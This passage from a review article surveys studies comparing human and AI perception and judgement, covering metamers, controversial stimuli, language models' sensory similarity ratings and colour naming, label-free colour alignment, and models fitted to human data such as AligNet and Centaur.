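Other networks also had trouble with these items. How well people recognised a network's metamers depended closely on how well other networks recognised them. Each network therefore seems to ignore some information that its task does not require it to ignore. If recognising cats, for example, required every network to discard the same information, the networks would recognise each other's metamers. Adversarial training, in which a network practises on images altered to mislead it, made the metamers easier for people to recognise but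 did not close the gap between people and networks.

Metamers prove that a network can treat inputs as equivalent when people do not, but they are poor evidence of how common such inputs are. A huge number of images can produce the same response at a late layer, and a search that starts from noise will tend to end at a strange one. A network could have many metamers that people can't recognise and still agree with people about almost every photograph.

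### Controversial stimuli

Ordinary items are also poor at showing which of several models is most like people, because good models give the same answers to most of them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte synthesised images on which two models disagree, then used people's judgements of those images to determine which model was more like people.

The first experiment used handwritten digits. Suppose the researchers want an image that model A classifies as a 3 and model B classifies as a 7. For each image, they calculate four numbers: the probability A assigns to 3, one minus the probability A assigns to 7, the probability B assigns to 7, and one minus the probability B assigns to 3. The smallest of the four is the image's controversy score.

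To find an image that model A classifies as a 3 and model B as a 7, a program starts with noise and adjusts the pixels to raise a score, much as in the search for metamers. The score is the smallest of four numbers: the probability each model gives to its own digit, and one minus the probability it gives to the other model's digit. If A gives 0.9 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, while B gives 0.8 to 7 and 0.1 to 3, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is 0.8. Because the score is the smallest number, it is high only when both models give a high probability to their own digit and a low probability to the other's.

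People then judged how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present. If model A classifies an image as a 3 and model B classifies it as a 7, a person's judgment that it shows a 7 is evidence against model A. A judgment that it shows no digit is evidence against both models, an answer people could not have given if forced to choose between 3 and 7.

The model that best predicted people's judgements of the digits classifies an image by how well it can generate that image as each possible digit. In a second experiment, which used small photographs of objects, the best predictor was a model that had learned both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are. Neither model fully explained people's judgements. Both results fit Jaini and colleagues' later suggestion about generative training, but the competing models also differed in other ways.

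Golan and others applied the method to language in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. People saw pairs of sentences and chose the one they thought more likely to occur in natural text. To make a pair, the researchers could start from a real sentence and replace one word at a time, looking for a version that one model rated at least as likely as the original and another rated much less likely. If people choose the original, the first model has made a mistake that ordinary sentences might never have exposed.

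The comparison covered nine models, from simple ones that count short sequences of words to transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, matched human judgments best but still had clear failures. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest, although researchers could apply the same procedure to any model that assigns probabilities to sentences.

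Controversial stimuli cannot expose a mistake that all the candidate models share. If both models in a pair identify cats by their fur, they will agree about a cat with elephant skin, so the search will not produce one. The best-performing model is therefore only the most human-like of those tested. Metamers don't have this limitation because they require only one model, but researchers must make a set for each model to show which of two is better.

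Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) extends the idea to brain activity, which leading models had seemed to predict equally well. The researchers used the models to synthesise images meant to control precisely how neurons fire. They showed these images to monkeys while recording from their brains, and the results separated the models. The test concerns monkeys' neurons, so it is not direct evidence about human judgements, but it shows that models that perform equally well on existing images may differ on new ones.

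### Are artificial items a fair test?

Neither people nor networks normally encounter images of elephant-skinned cats or noise-like metamers, so it may seem unfair to penalize a network for failing on them. This objection is strongest for items where people have had more relevant experience. Most people have seen shadows, cartoons and road signs all their lives, while a network trained on ImageNet learns mostly from photographs, so people's advantage on silhouettes could come from practice.

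In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers tried to remove this inequality by having people and networks learn new categories from specially designed items that neither had seen. Each item had several features, and some predicted its category better than others. The networks learned to use whichever feature was most predictive. People often ignored highly predictive features that were clearly visible and relied on overall shape or colour, even when these were less reliable. When they could use neither shape nor colour, people failed to learn the task at all. A network that had already learned to favour shape still switched to the most predictive feature.

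Unfamiliar items alone therefore cannot explain why people and networks differ. The difference might still come from experience, because the people in the experiment had spent their lives looking at other objects and may have learned from them to attend to overall shape. Malhotra and colleagues instead attribute it to the limits of human cognitive capacity, which keep people from using every feature that would help them. Giving people and networks equal experience of the test items does not show which explanation is right.

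Whether the items are fair also depends on the claim being tested. A sample of holiday photographs is better than any metamer for estimating how often a model will mislabel such photographs. But a claim that a network recognises objects as people do should also hold for unusual pictures, since people's responses to many of them are stable and often confident. Similarly, psychologists study optical illusions, which are rare in daily life, because they can distinguish between theories of vision that make the same predictions about ordinary scenes.

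According to Deutschlandfunk, the *iScience* researchers consider their results important for self-driving cars and visual prostheses, because people rely on rough outlines in fog, at dusk or when something blocks part of the view. But a black silhouette only loosely imitates those conditions. Its outline is perfectly sharp, while fog blurs outlines and leaves some colour and background. Photographs taken in fog would test more directly whether a car's vision system fails there.

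## Comparisons across the senses and in language

A person who compares two colours in an experiment sees two coloured patches. A language model that accepts only text cannot see them, so researchers give it written stand-ins, such as the codes #FF0000 for red and #A020F0 for purple. These codes specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should show. For a sound, the stand-in might be a frequency or the name of an instrument, and for a taste, a word such as "sugar". The person and the model therefore judge different inputs that stand for the same thing.

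Some stand-ins contain more information than others. The word "violin" contains nothing about how a violin sounds, so a model has to rely on what it has learned. A colour code contains red, green and blue values, so a simple program could subtract one code's values from another's and get a rough similarity score without any knowledge of how colours look to people. Agreement between a person and a model therefore means less when the stand-in itself provides part of the answer.

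### Six kinds of sensation

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were. Each prompt explained the task, gave three example pairs with human ratings, and left the rating of a new pair blank. The researchers collected ten ratings per pair from each model and correlated the averages with human data.

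For loudness and taste, the human data recorded how often people mistook one stimulus for another. The researchers converted these mistakes into similarities with a formula:

similarity of *x* and *y* = √(*p*(*xy*) × *p*(*yx*) / (*p*(*xx*) × *p*(*yy*)))

Here *p*(*xy*) is the share of times people took *x* for *y*, and *p*(*xx*) is the share of times they identified *x* correctly. Suppose people identify salt and a salt substitute correctly 60% of the time, and mistake each for the other 30% of the time. The similarity is then 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

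| Domain | What people judged | Highest correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The correlations are highest for pitch, loudness and colour, which are also the domains where a number can specify the stimulus. There is no such scale for the difference between a clarinet and an oboe, but the eight loudness tones, for example, differed only in decibels, so subtraction was enough to work out which were closest.

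For pitch and consonants, Marjieh and colleagues collected new human data, which the models could not have seen in training. They split the raters into two groups and found that the groups' averages correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. Because GPT-4 matched or exceeded both figures, the researchers describe it as on par with people. But by the reliability formulas described earlier, a perfect model would reach at least 0.95 for pitch and 0.68 for consonants. GPT-4 came close to that level for pitch but not for consonants.

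The ratings also reproduced some well-known patterns. People generally rate two notes as less similar the further apart they are, but both their ratings and the models' rise again when the notes are exactly an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other. The researchers also used multidimensional scaling, which places items as points so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities as closely as possible. The notes formed a spiral with one turn per octave. With GPT-4's ratings, colours formed the colour wheel, and consonants grouped by where in the mouth or throat a speaker produces them.

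Better training on text is a more likely explanation for GPT-4's results for colour than its training on images. Its advantage over the average of the two older models was about the same for colour (0.15) as for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14), and images should not help with the last three.

All three models are now old. A newer study, *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026), looked for the same patterns inside four small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Singh and Chopra gave each model a short phrase such as "The description of color given as", followed by a code, and recorded every layer's activity. They compared it with the human data on colour, pitch and taste that Marjieh and colleagues had compiled, and with ratings of emotion words.

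A colour wheel appeared in the early-middle layers and then faded, although it partly returned in later layers of the Qwen model. Pitch formed an arc in the intermediate layers, and emotions kept their human-like arrangement through more of the later layers than colours did. Taste was less stable. Its overall layout resembled the human one, but the similarities between individual pairs of tastes matched less well. The models were not asked to compare anything, so they did not produce these arrangements to answer a question about similarity. Singh and Chopra report no comparison with distances calculated directly from the colour codes, so the codes may still have contributed to the colour wheel.

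### Colour names in different languages

If a model learned about colour from language, its judgements might vary with the language it is using. Russian speakers have separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), while English speakers usually call both "blue". Marjieh and colleagues asked 103 English speakers, 51 Russian speakers and the GPT models to name 330 colours, choosing from 15 names in the language of the test. The people saw the colours, while the models received them as codes, which were the same in both languages.

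GPT-4 distinguished the two Russian blues. *Siniy* was its most common name for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for the Russian speakers. It also distinguished violet from lilac much as the speakers did. Each colour had the same code in both languages, so the change in GPT-4's answers must have come from the language of the prompt and the list of names.

GPT-4's colour names only partly matched people's. The researchers measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of sorting items into groups and corrects for chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against the English speakers and 0.54 against the Russian speakers. Two experiments with English speakers agreed more closely with each other, scoring 0.73 to 0.75, even though they used different methods. GPT-4 also overused "turquoise", which was its most common name for 46 colours, while it was people's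 most common name for 15.

Success in Russian does not guarantee success in other languages. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that accept images, using prompts in ten languages, and finds that the models did not show similar patterns of colour naming in related languages. The researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to training factors, such as the amount of each language in the data.

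### Matching colours without labels

Representational similarity analysis assumes that a person's red corresponds to the model's red, then tests whether red has similar relations to the other colours in both systems. A stricter test removes the labels and checks whether the relations alone are enough to match the person's colours to the model's.

Suppose people put red and orange 0.2 apart, orange and blue 0.8 apart, and red and blue 1.0 apart. A model has three unlabelled colours, X, Y and Z. X and Y are 0.3 apart, Y and Z are 0.7 apart, and X and Z are 1.0 apart. To test a pairing, the researcher subtracts each human distance from the corresponding model distance, squares the results and adds them up:

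| Red, orange and blue paired with | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.02 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.14 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.50 |

The other three possible pairings all score above 0.7, so the best guess is that X is red, Y is orange and Z is blue. The researcher looks at the labels only after making this guess, to check whether it was right.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, applied this idea to 93 colours. That many colours have more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible pairings, far too many to check. The method, called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, therefore allows partial matches. It builds a table, Γ, in which each entry gives the weight of the match between one human colour and one model colour. It then searches for the table that minimises:

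Σ (*D*(*ij*) − *D′*(*kl*))² × Γ(*ik*) × Γ(*jl*)

*D*(*ij*) is the human distance between colours *i* and *j*, and *D′*(*kl*) is the model's distance between colours *k* and *l*. A difference between these distances adds to the total only to the extent that the table matches *i* with *k* and *j* with *l*. The search can settle on a pairing that is better than similar pairings but not the best overall, so the researchers ran it 500 times with different settings and starting points and kept the best result. A colour counted as correctly matched if its strongest match was the same colour. Random matching would get about one colour in 93 right.

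The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from colour codes. The researchers calculated distances between the colours in RGB, which describes colours by their red, green and blue values. They also used a standard colour-difference formula based on LAB, which is designed to reflect how people see colour. The table compares each set of ratings or distances with the ratings from people with typical colour vision.

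| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation of similarities | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and LAB had similar correlations with people's judgements, but label-free matching identified 85 of the 93 colours for GPT-4 and only four for LAB. GPT-4's ratings were therefore not just distances calculated in one of these two colour systems. Agreement about broad groups, such as reds and blues, can be enough for a high correlation, as with the animals and vehicles in the earlier example.

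The matching rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts near misses as failures. A method that matched every colour with its immediate neighbour on the colour wheel would score zero. Many of GPT-3.5's mismatches were of this kind, so 11.8% understates how much of the human arrangement it reproduced. The low rate for people with colour blindness shows that failing the test is no evidence that a system lacks colour perception.

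Kawakita and colleagues also gave coloured patches, the same kind of input people received, to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. This version matched slightly fewer colours than the one that received codes, so seeing the patches did not make its judgements more human-like.

### Words for sensations and movements

Most words evoke several kinds of experience at once. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and models on about 4,442 English words, using two existing collections of human ratings. The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, cover seven properties that the researchers call non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, record how much people experience a word's meaning through six senses and through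 actions with five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling and how much by moving the torso.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Their initial responses to the Lancaster questions included objections that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word instead.

Agreement was high for the non-sensorimotor properties. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, compared with 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. The researchers also compared each model with individual people. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor properties, they found no clear evidence that the model agreed with people less than pairs of people agreed with each other. The same was true of only four of 24 comparisons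 for the senses and two of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

The decline was less regular when Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare how people and models related the words to each other. For the OpenAI models, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensorimotor properties, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, the correlations for the senses and movement were both more than 0.2 lower and did not differ significantly from each other.

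The researchers offer two explanations for the results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, so a model has little to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings cannot separate these explanations because the models lacked both the descriptions and the body.

To see what training on images had changed, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. The older model in each pair had trained only on text. For each of the 18 properties, they calculated how much agreement with people had improved and how closely people's ratings of that property correlated with their ratings for vision. GPT-4 had improved most on properties related to vision, including touch and how easily people can picture something. The correlation with human ratings of concreteness rose from 0.71 for GPT-3.5 to 0.93 for GPT-4, while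 the correlation for pleasantness, which has less to do with vision, rose only from 0.90 to 0.93. A property's connection with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across properties for the OpenAI models, and 26% for the Google models.

This pattern is consistent with images helping, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways, such as their training text. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later model that handles audio and video as well as text and images. On 3,611 words from the Lancaster Norms, GPT-4o's ratings for vision correlated with human ratings at 0.44, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4. Its ratings for hearing were also no closer to people's (0.69, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4).

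More kinds of input therefore do not reliably bring a model's ratings closer to people's. But GPT-4 had also trained on images, so the comparison doesn't show whether images help a model that has seen only text. GPT-4o may also be smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, but at the time of the study it charged about a twelfth as much for text sent to GPT-4o as for text sent to GPT-4.

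### Giving people and models the same input

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues avoided the difference in inputs by showing models the same photographs that people had seen. Their *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) uses 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. Several models that accept text and images, including GPT-4o, rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how similar the rocks looked in each of the 64,620 possible pairs.

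The researchers turned each model's ratings into a map with eight dimensions, then rotated and stretched it to best fit the human data. People had separately rated the rocks for properties such as lightness and shininess. The table gives correlations between those properties and the corresponding dimensions of three models. ResNet-50 doesn't answer questions, so its similarities come from its representations.

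| Property | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Red–green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o's ratings contained information about hue, despite its low score. When the researchers allowed its map ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation rose to 0.80. Hue had influenced the ratings only slightly, so the smaller map mostly left it out.

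Sanders and colleagues then tested whether the maps could also predict how people classify rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. According to a standard theory, people classify a new item by its similarity to examples they remember. The similarity between two rocks is e^(−*cd*), where *d* is the distance between them on the map and *c* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the simplest version of the theory, if a rock's similarities to the remembered granites add up to 0.9 and its similarities to the remembered basalts add up to 0.3, a person choosing between the two will say "granite" 75% of the time.

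With GPT-4o's map, the theory accounted for 89.5% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 83.5% for a map based on people's own similarity ratings. The figure was 86.0% with Llama 4 Scout's map and 55.0% with ResNet-50's. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's ratings are a less noisy version of human ones. This is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human map a rough estimate. When the researchers added five more properties that people had rated, the gap between the GPT-4o and human maps almost disappeared (92.8% and 92.1%).

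Models that receive sound have done less well. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tests eight speech models on sound symbolism, the tendency to connect the sound of a word with a quality such as roundness. Many people, for instance, match "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. The models were given human recordings, but the best of them reached barely half the human ceiling. They also didn't use the sound features that influence people, such as how energy is divided between low and high frequencies.

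An earlier study of the same tendency, *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025), reports a maximum correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, from a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The ratings of larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash were less similar to people's. The models' ratings were closer to people's for invented words than for real ones, perhaps because the meaning of a real word interferes with judgements of its sound.

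With written sentences, too, people and models receive the same input. In their study of figurative language, Bollepally and colleagues had students and models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning each sentence was. They compared the ratings in two ways. First, they averaged the answers to each question over all the sentences in a category, such as idioms, and correlated the students' 40 averages with the models'. Second, they used representational similarity analysis to compare how far apart the sentences were from one another across all 40 questions.

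| Model | Agreement on ratings | Agreement on relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Three of the four models agreed with people more on the ratings than on the relations. Llama was the exception, but its agreement on relations fell to 0.19 when the researchers changed the prompt. Agreement was generally higher for plain and emotional sentences than for idioms and slang.

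Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from differently organised representations of language. Their data give only limited support for this, because both measures use the models' ratings rather than their internal activity. The first measure also averages ratings, which can hide errors. If a model rated "break a leg" too high for alarm and "hit the sack" too low, the two errors could cancel out in the average for idioms but would still distort the distances between sentences.

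The researchers also found no consistent benefit from size among three Gemma models. The largest was better than the middle one at relating slang sentences (0.69 versus 0.43), but agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The three models came from different generations, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

### Perceptual structure or repeated descriptions?

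Marjieh and colleagues interpret their results as a minimum estimate of how much perceptual information language contains. People use colour words in ways that reflect how colours look to them. They might call a sunset orange and red, for example, but seldom orange and green. A model trained to predict such sentences could learn which colours are similar even if no sentence states this. Marjieh and colleagues point out that people blind from birth can also have a rich understanding of colour.

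The results could also mean that models repeat what people have written about perception. Music textbooks explain that notes an octave apart sound alike, and art books describe the colour wheel. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, it referred to octaves and frequency ratios, as a textbook would. The wording of the questions may have encouraged this. The colour prompts mentioned that "people" had described the colours, and Xu and colleagues asked what human beings experience, so a model could have answered with what it had learned about people.

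Both accounts predict the pitch spiral and the colour wheel, so neither pattern favours either one. Both also predict poor results on movement if people rarely write about it. They differ on comparisons that nobody has written down. The 93 colours in Kawakita and colleagues' study form 4,278 pairs, and published text is unlikely to compare more than a few of them. GPT-4's success on that test is therefore evidence against simple repetition. The model could still have combined general statements about colour with the numbers in the codes, and because it was also trained on images, language alone may not explain the result.

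GPT-3.5 is a better test of what a model can learn from language alone because it was trained only on text. Its correlation of 0.54 for taste is more informative than its 0.89 for loudness, because the names of flavours contain no measurements. But Marjieh and colleagues took the taste data from published research, so the data might have been in the model's training text.

Lee and colleagues looked for signs that models relied on word statistics when they rated sensory experience. They measured how differently pairs of words are used in text, and correlated this with how differently people or models rated the same words across the six senses. If the models relied on usage more than people do, their correlations should have been clearly higher, but they ranged from 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.14 for people. This is only weak evidence against the repetition account, because the measure of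 usage would not capture explicit statements such as "coffee smells strong".

The models' success in the rock study is harder to explain as repetition, because probably nobody has described how similar thousands of pairs of rock photographs look. But the models were given the photographs, so the result shows what training on images and text together can achieve, not how much perceptual structure there is in language alone.

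Evidence also suggests that descriptions leave out some of what people see. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compares people's visual judgements of materials with their verbal descriptions, using the same label-free matching as Kawakita and colleagues. The judgements and descriptions matched by broad category but not item by item. A model that learned only from such descriptions could group materials broadly as people do but still fail to tell which samples look most alike. A large body of text may preserve more detail, because it contains far more descriptions than one experiment can collect.

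## Models trained to reproduce human judgements

Most of the models described so far had not been fitted to people's answers in the tests they took. When GPT-4's ratings produced a colour wheel, the match therefore showed what its general training had taught it. Researchers can also adjust a model's weights until it gives the answers people gave. Agreement with those answers then shows mainly that the fitting worked. Evidence that the model judges as people do has to come from held-out data, meaning people, items or tasks that the researchers kept out of training.

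### Four kinds of held-out test

Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of people's answers to 1,000 odd-one-out questions, including the one about the fox, the starfish and the cat.

The easiest test for a model is to predict how new people will answer the questions it was trained on. A program that stored the most common answer to each question would do well, even if it had no information about animals. But it would have no stored answer for a new triplet, such as a lobster, a wolf and a dog. To predict that answer, a model must have learned something that applies to more than one triplet.

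New wording is usually even harder. The researchers might ask which two animals belong together, or describe a zookeeper who has to put two of them in the same building. A model that had learned to respond to the phrase "odd one out" could fail, even though the animals are the same. The hardest test is a new task, such as rating how alike two animals are or remembering a list of their names. A model can succeed there only if some regularity in human behaviour carries over from one task to another.

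This order is only approximate, because a new task can be almost the same as an old one and a new item can be very different from anything in training. A good result also means little without a comparison with the same model before fitting, because a model trained on a lot of text or images may already predict people's judgements fairly well.

### How AligNet works

Retraining a large vision model takes far more similarity judgements than people can supply. AligNet, a method Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, addresses this by training a teacher model on human choices, then using the teacher's judgements to train student models.

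The teacher is a large pretrained vision model with an affine transformation fitted to its representations. The transformation multiplies each representation, which is a list of numbers, by a fixed table of weights and adds a constant to each result. Suppose a model gives a lizard 3 for "green" and 1 for "animal", a fern 3 and 0, and a dog 0 and 1. The lizard is then 1 unit from the fern and 3 from the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the transformation halves the first number and multiplies the second by four, the lizard is 4 units from the fern and 1.5 from the dog, so the fern becomes the odd one out.

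The researchers chose the weights so that the teacher's choices and uncertainty matched human data from THINGS. The teacher scored 61.7% on test data from the same collection, against a ceiling of 66.67%. Such a transformation can strengthen, weaken or combine what is already in a representation, but it cannot add information about a picture. So the pretrained model must already have encoded much of what people use to compare objects, but weighted it differently from people.

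Next, the researchers applied the teacher to ImageNet and grouped the photographs into clusters with similar representations. They drew triplets from these clusters, most of which contained two related pictures and a less closely related third. The teacher assigned a probability to each possible choice in a triplet. Because no person judged these triplets, the researchers could make as many as they wanted.

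Finally, they trained the students to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

divergence = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a choice and *q* is the student's. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three pictures and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.18. It falls to 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. The student therefore learns which triplets are hard to decide as well as which picture to pick.

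### How far AligNet's gains extend

The students included models originally trained to classify images, match them to text, describe them in words, or find patterns in them without labels. All of them improved on THINGS, by 21% to 74% of their original scores. This is a fairly easy test, because the students learned from a teacher that had been trained on THINGS.

Levels is a harder test, made up of odd-one-out judgements that the researchers collected for the study. Coarse questions compare three broadly different things. Fine questions compare three things from one category, such as three dogs. Boundary questions compare two things from one category and one from another. The table gives the range of scores across models.

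| Level | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

ViT-B, an ordinary image classifier, scored lowest on coarse questions, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, so it had almost no human-like basis for comparing broadly different things. Some scores are above the human figure because the researchers compared models with the majority answer. The better classifiers had little room to improve on boundary questions.

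The fine questions are a harder test of generalisation because THINGS triplets compare different kinds of object, so they do not directly teach a model which of three dogs people find least like the others. Most students improved anyway, though none reached the human figure. DINOv1, the best model before training, may not have improved. Muttenthaler and colleagues report 62.92% for it both before and after training, but they also report 7.84% as the smallest relative gain at this level.

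When an AligNet student and a comparison model without the human-aligned training disagreed, every participant sided with the student more often. As with controversial stimuli, this is stronger evidence than a higher average score.

Other tests used new tasks, but all still concerned the similarity of objects. The students' correlations with human similarity ratings rose by a factor of up to 6.3, and their correlations with the way people arranged pictures on a screen rose by a factor of up to 14.5. Such multiples can exaggerate a change when the starting correlation is low. For example, a correlation that rose from 0.02 to 0.29 would have increased by a factor of 14.5 but would still be weak.

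Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers built the training set. Most triplets set two related pictures against a third, so the student models learned to keep related things together whatever the exact probabilities were. Photographs from the same everyday category, such as dogs, moved closer together, while photographs from different broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, moved apart. In a standard classifier, lizards moved away from plants and fruits and towards other animals. Mehta and Bonner's networks, which learned only eight broad classes, show that a model can gain much of this broad organisation without any human similarity judgements.

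### Uncertainty, Gemini and practical gains

People's response times provide a check on a measure that nobody used to train the students. Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated a student's uncertainty as the entropy of its three probabilities:

entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while an even three-way split gives 1.10, the maximum. If a model is uncertain about the questions that people find hard, its entropy should be high on those that people answer slowly.

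On coarse questions, the correlation between uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. It also rose on fine questions, from at most 0.16, and on boundary questions, from between 0.21 and 0.43. The students had learned from the teacher's estimates of uncertainty but not from response times, so they did somewhat more than reproduce their training data.

The students also scored well above Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Levels. The comparison favours the students because they, unlike the Gemini models, were trained on odd-one-out judgements. It shows that general training on images and text had not produced what AligNet added, at least in models from 2025. More recent models may be closer. In Athreya and Malladi's 2026 study, GPT-5.5 matched the majority on 56.2% of THINGS triplets, still below the teacher's 61.7%, although the two tests used different triplets.

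AligNet also improved performance on tasks that don't involve predicting human judgements. In one-shot learning, a model sees a single labelled example of each category and then classifies new pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this on ten collections of images, of subjects such as birds, flowers and places, and accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on a collection of pet images became 2.7 times higher. A model that already places lizards near other animals can learn more about what else belongs in the category from one picture of a lizard labelled "animal".

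Two further tests measured robustness. In the BREEDS benchmarks, a model learns a category from some of its members and is tested on others. For example, it might learn "dog" from terriers and then have to recognise spaniels. All the models improved on all four benchmarks. On ImageNet-A, which consists of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

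These gains are useful whether or not the students have become more like people internally. They also show that a model can resemble people without losing accuracy, whereas the usual ways of raising accuracy in one family of vision models lowered alignment with human perception. But eight of the 40 one-shot cases did not improve, so a human-like arrangement does not help with everything.

### How Centaur learned to predict people's choices

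AligNet is specialised for similarity judgements. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model designed to predict human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

Centaur's training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. Each participant's session is written out as text that begins with the instructions and then lists what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, in another they remember letters, and in a third they predict the weather from tarot cards. Psych-101 also includes the THINGS odd-one-out task, with words in place of photographs, so a choice might be among "tablet", "fox" and "vent".

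Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They left its weights unchanged and trained small adapters added to its layers. The adapters contain about 100 million numbers, equal to 0.15% of the model's original weights. The model read each session but was trained to predict only the person's choices, not the instructions. Training made one pass through the data and took about five days on a single graphics processor.

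The researchers scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Confidence therefore improves a model's score only when its prediction is right. For comparison, the researchers also scored the original Llama and 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of them designed by psychologists to explain particular kinds of behaviour.

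| What was new | Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Experiments in Psych-101 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Structure | Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first row, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur's score corresponds to typically giving a 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

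The second row describes a test with new wording. In the two-step task, a person first chooses one of two spaceships. Each spaceship usually goes to a particular planet, where the person chooses an alien to ask for treasure. Psych-101 includes this version but not one with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Centaur predicted people's choices in the magic-carpet version well, so its predictions did not depend on the space-travel story.

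The third row tests a change of structure, using a slot-machine task with three options. Psych-101 contains such tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so Centaur had trained on tasks with both fewer and more options. Centaur's large lead here is partly due to the cognitive model's poor performance. That model's settings came from a task with two options, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 that random guessing among three would give.

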